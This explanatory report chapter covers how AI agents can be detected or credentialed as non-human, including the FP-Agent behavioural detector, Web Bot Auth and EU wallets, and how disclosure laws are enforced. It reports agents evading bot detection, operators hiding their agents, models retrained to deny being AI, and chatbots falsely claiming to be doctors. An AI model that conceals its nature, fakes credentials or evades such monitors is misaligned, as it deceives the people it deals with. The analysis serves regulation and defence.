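Wang and colleagues built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and recorded how visitors used it. They compared 56 students with seven browsing agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 tasks, and the students completed 546. They used 80% of this data to train a detector called FP-Agent and the rest to test it.

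FP-Agent can use two kinds of evidence, one of which is the browser's technical details, such as screen size and fonts. These were only moderately useful, because several agents run in an ordinary browser on the user's own computer. With these details alone, the detector scored about 0.82 on a scale where 1 means perfect identification.

Behaviour was far more informative, with a score of 0.999. People type with an uneven rhythm and move the pointer across the page. The agents pasted text or typed with mechanical regularity, scrolled in jumps, and moved the pointer straight to whatever they clicked. FP-Agent could identify all seven agents and tell them apart.

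Cloudflare's free bot detection stopped only Manus, while the other six agents completed the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so Wang and colleagues think the filter probably recognised Manus because it identified itself. If so, the filter detected only the agent that disclosed what it was. The researchers tested only the free version, and Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

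FP-Agent's results come from favourable conditions, since its training included examples of all seven agents. When the researchers tested it on a type of task left out of its training, its score on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, though adding the browser details kept it above 0.93. It also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy with both kinds of evidence. Developers can build agents to evade such detection, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race.

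Such a detector wouldn't have helped Laura Mack, because an email doesn't record how its author typed or moved a mouse. A website that uses one also has to monitor the typing and mouse movements of every visitor, including people who have nothing to do with an agent.

#### When the detector accuses a person

A false positive is a person whom the detector mistakes for an agent. FP-Agent made almost no mistakes, but its final test included only about 109 visits by humans. Even if it had identified them all correctly, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be almost 3%, by the rule of thumb that the true error rate can be as high as about 3/*n* when a test produces no errors in *n* independent tries. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because each student made nearly ten visits, and visits by the same person are not fully independent.

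Students also don't represent everyone online. A person who navigates with a keyboard because she cannot use a mouse, or who lets a password manager fill in a form, might look more like an agent than the students did.

As with the blocking filter described earlier, a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how common agents are. Suppose a discussion forum requires agents to identify themselves and uses a detector to find those that don't. The forum receives 100,000 visits, 1% of them from undeclared agents. The detector catches 99% of those visits and wrongly flags 3% of visits from people.

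- The forum has 1,000 agent visits, and the detector flags 990 of them.
- It has 99,000 human visits, and the detector flags 2,970 of them.
- Altogether the detector flags 3,960 visits, of which only a quarter come from agents.

A detector that catches 99% of agents would therefore be wrong three times out of four when it accused someone. In general, the chance that a flagged visit comes from an agent is

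*a* × *d* / (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Here *a* is the share of visits that come from agents, *d* is the share of agents the detector catches (99% throughout the table), and *f* is the share of people it wrongly flags. All the numbers are invented except the 3%, which is roughly the upper limit from FP-Agent's small human test.

| People wrongly flagged | Chance of an agent if 1% of visits are agents | Chance of an agent if 10% of visits are agents |
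|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | 79% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the forum ran such a test, with the same accuracy, on the 3,960 flagged visits, it would flag about 980 agents and 89 people, so about 92% of those it flagged would be agents. But two tests that rely on typing rhythm would probably make many of the same mistakes.

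A positive result from one detector may justify asking a visitor to confirm that she is human, or examining an account more closely, but it would be a poor basis for a fine or a permanent ban. Even a correct result would not prove that an operator had broken a disclosure law, because an agent that reads a web page may never interact with a person.

### What can an agent credential prove?

An agent credential avoids many of these errors because the agent supplies the evidence. The credential is verifiable digital proof that a system is an AI agent, and ideally it also shows whom the agent acts for.

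Most websites receive a short description of each visitor's browser, but any visitor can send a false one. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, adds a signature that is much harder to fake. As with the digital red cross, the agent's operator keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, such as the website's address and an expiry time. The website then checks the signature against the published key.

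A match shows that someone with the operator's secret key signed the request. An impostor who copies the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature without that key, and a signature made for one website will not work on another. This would let a shop that trusts a particular agent admit it without analysing how it types.

The signature does not prove that the agent is well behaved. Anyone who stole the key could also use it to sign requests until the operator withdrew it. A restaurant owner would not learn that an AI agent had booked a table unless the booking software displayed a note based on the signature.

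#### Why a missing credential proves little

Web Bot Auth is voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't take part, and participating agents can choose which requests to sign. An unsigned request may come from a person, from an agent whose developer has not adopted the standard, or from an agent whose operator wants to hide it.

Suppose a website has 900 human visitors and 100 agents, of which 60 sign their requests. The 60 signatures reliably identify agents, but 40 of the 940 unsigned visitors are agents too. If 95 of the agents signed, only five of the 905 unsigned visitors would be agents. Those five would probably belong to the operators with the most to hide, and a website that assumed every unsigned visitor was human would mistakenly trust them.

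A personhood credential would be better evidence that a person is involved, but people can lend or sell one, and it creates the privacy and access problems already described.

#### Who stands behind the agent?

The EU's digital identity wallets could help identify the customer who sent an agent, which Web Bot Auth does not necessarily do. The wallets are apps in which people can keep official proof of identity and other documents, and choose which details to share. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026.

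Lawmakers designed the wallets for people and organisations and do not require their use with AI agents, but such a use is possible. For example, a traveller could use her wallet to sign a statement that a particular agent may book her a hotel room for up to €200. The hotel would check the agent's signature to identify the company running it, and the traveller's statement to confirm that a real customer had authorised the booking. She might not have to reveal her name until the hotel accepted the booking.

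The European Commission proposed a similar wallet for businesses in November 2025. This wallet would be more useful when the agent works for a landlord or a dealership, because the customer could check that the agent has authority to make an offer. Such a check might have reduced the Toronto customer's uncertainty about whether "Quinn" was authorized to buy his car, but it would not have prevented Quinn from getting the price wrong.

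Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme, the "A-corp", a legal entity run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its legal actions would have to carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and the law would disregard any action without one.

This gives agents a reason to carry a certificate, since nobody could rely on a contract that lacked one. It also puts the people they deal with at risk. If a landlord's A-corp promised a tenant more time but left off its certificate, it could later deny the promise. The tenant would need a rule that let her rely on the promise unless she had good reason to doubt it. The certificate would also be of little use against an agent that only tries to persuade or befriend someone, because such an agent has no contract to enforce.

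Arbel and colleagues do not think enough agents would adopt the system voluntarily, and discuss making it compulsory. A mandate would bring in companies that want to do business openly, but an operator that ignored the duty to disclose could also ignore the duty to carry a certificate.

### How have authorities used the law?

It is unclear how many cases have been brought under California's 2018 bot law, the later state laws or Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. A count of lawsuits could understate enforcement, because authorities can settle complaints without going to court. By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for only four months, too little time for most investigations to lead to a fine.

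PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that American attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are using long-standing laws on consumer protection, professional licences, privacy and advertising, instead of new AI laws, to act against AI products.

Consumer protection laws generally forbid businesses from misleading customers about something that matters to their decisions. A state could argue that a company does this when it uses an unlabelled agent, and cite the steep fall in purchases in the 2019 sales experiment as evidence that customers care. The company could cite the newer research in reply. A disclosure law avoids this dispute by making the label compulsory.

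Two prominent lawsuits, from California and Arizona, accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety, which is a different complaint from failing to disclose that an agent is an AI. California's suit also accuses the company of developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* describes the other suit. People who open ChatGPT know that it is an AI, so these cases are unlikely to settle much about agents that pass as human.

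The suits do suggest another route to enforcement. If a company publicly promises that its model will never deny being an AI, and the model often does, a state might treat the promise as deceptive. That would make companies' own rules somewhat enforceable, though it might also encourage companies to promise less.

#### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

A dispute over Character.AI is closer to a case of hidden identity. Its users chat with AI characters, some of which present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the platform's owner, asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business or its data (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). An earlier investigation by the states had found potential violations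 of consumer protection and privacy law.

Users know that Character.AI is an AI platform, so the main risk is that they will believe a character's claims about its qualifications. Diep's neurosurgeon test suggests they might have reason to believe them. An "AI" label does not correct a false claim to have treated patients, so laws on professional licences may be more useful here than a disclosure duty.

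The bankruptcy also shows a weakness of fines. An insolvent company may be unable to pay, and whoever buys its software and data may use them differently. The attorneys general worry that a buyer could reverse the restrictions that Character.AI has voluntarily placed on children's use. A court order that binds the buyer would be more useful than a large fine that is never paid.

#### A robocall that investigators traced

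In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Investigators traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million that September, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

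The federal case relied on false caller ID information, not on a failure to say that the voice was artificial. Investigators could trace the calls through phone companies' records. The calls also drew attention because thousands of people heard what sounded like the president saying something he was unlikely to say. An AI leasing agent that sends one tenant a plausible email attracts much less attention.

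#### Looking for violations without a complaint

Authorities would find more violations if they looked for them instead of waiting for complaints. Inspectors could pose as customers, write to leasing offices and car dealers, and ask whether they are dealing with a person.

If an agent conceals that it is an AI in every conversation, one test conversation produces evidence. If it does so in only one conversation in ten, an inspector needs 22 tests for a 90% chance of encountering the violation. If it does so in one in a hundred, the inspector needs about 230 for the same chance. Software could send most of the test messages, so an authority checking a large operator should be able to afford even 230 tests.

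The inspector still has to prove that an AI wrote the replies. People cannot reliably tell by reading them, and a program that guesses from the text could wrongly flag replies an employee wrote. The authority would need to ask the company for its records, which should show whether a model or an employee answered. A company might falsify them, but it would then be deliberately misleading investigators as well as omitting a label.

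Such tests also address the objection that nobody would ever discover violations of a disclosure law. In the earlier example, regulators had to catch more than one case in a thousand to make hiding the use of AI unprofitable. An authority could exceed that rate without receiving any complaints if it regularly tested large operators and fined them for each conversation in which their records showed they had done so.

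### Open-weight models and foreign operators

Open-weight models are much harder to control through their developers. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer cannot switch it off, update it or see what instructions it receives. The user can remove an external filter and retrain the model to deny being an AI. This problem already exists, since the open-weight LLaMa-3.1-405B could pass for human in five-minute chats.

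Banning open-weight models would be an extreme response to missing labels, since people also use them for research, private work and to avoid depending on a few large companies. Developers can still train them to be honest by default. Diep's results suggest this would be worth doing, because models given the same instructions differ so much in their behavior. Such training would mainly help businesses that use a model without changing it.

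Under the AI Act, a company that sells, under its own name, a product built on an open-weight model is normally the provider, so the duty to disclose still applies after the original developer loses control of the model. An authority can test the product and fine the company without knowing who trained the model.

A duty to disclose is also harder to enforce against operators abroad. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU that put their systems on its market, and California's bot law covers communication with people in California. A foreign company with European customers or a Californian bank account has business or assets that penalties could reach. A criminal group that runs an open-weight model on rented computers under a false name has much less for them to reach, and it already faces fraud charges if the police find it.

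Authorities can sometimes act against the businesses that such a group needs. Phone companies can refuse calls from customers who will not identify themselves, banks can stop payments, and web hosts can close accounts. These measures work against human fraudsters too, so nobody has to prove that an AI was talking. But a bank that is too quick to close accounts will close some that belong to honest customers.
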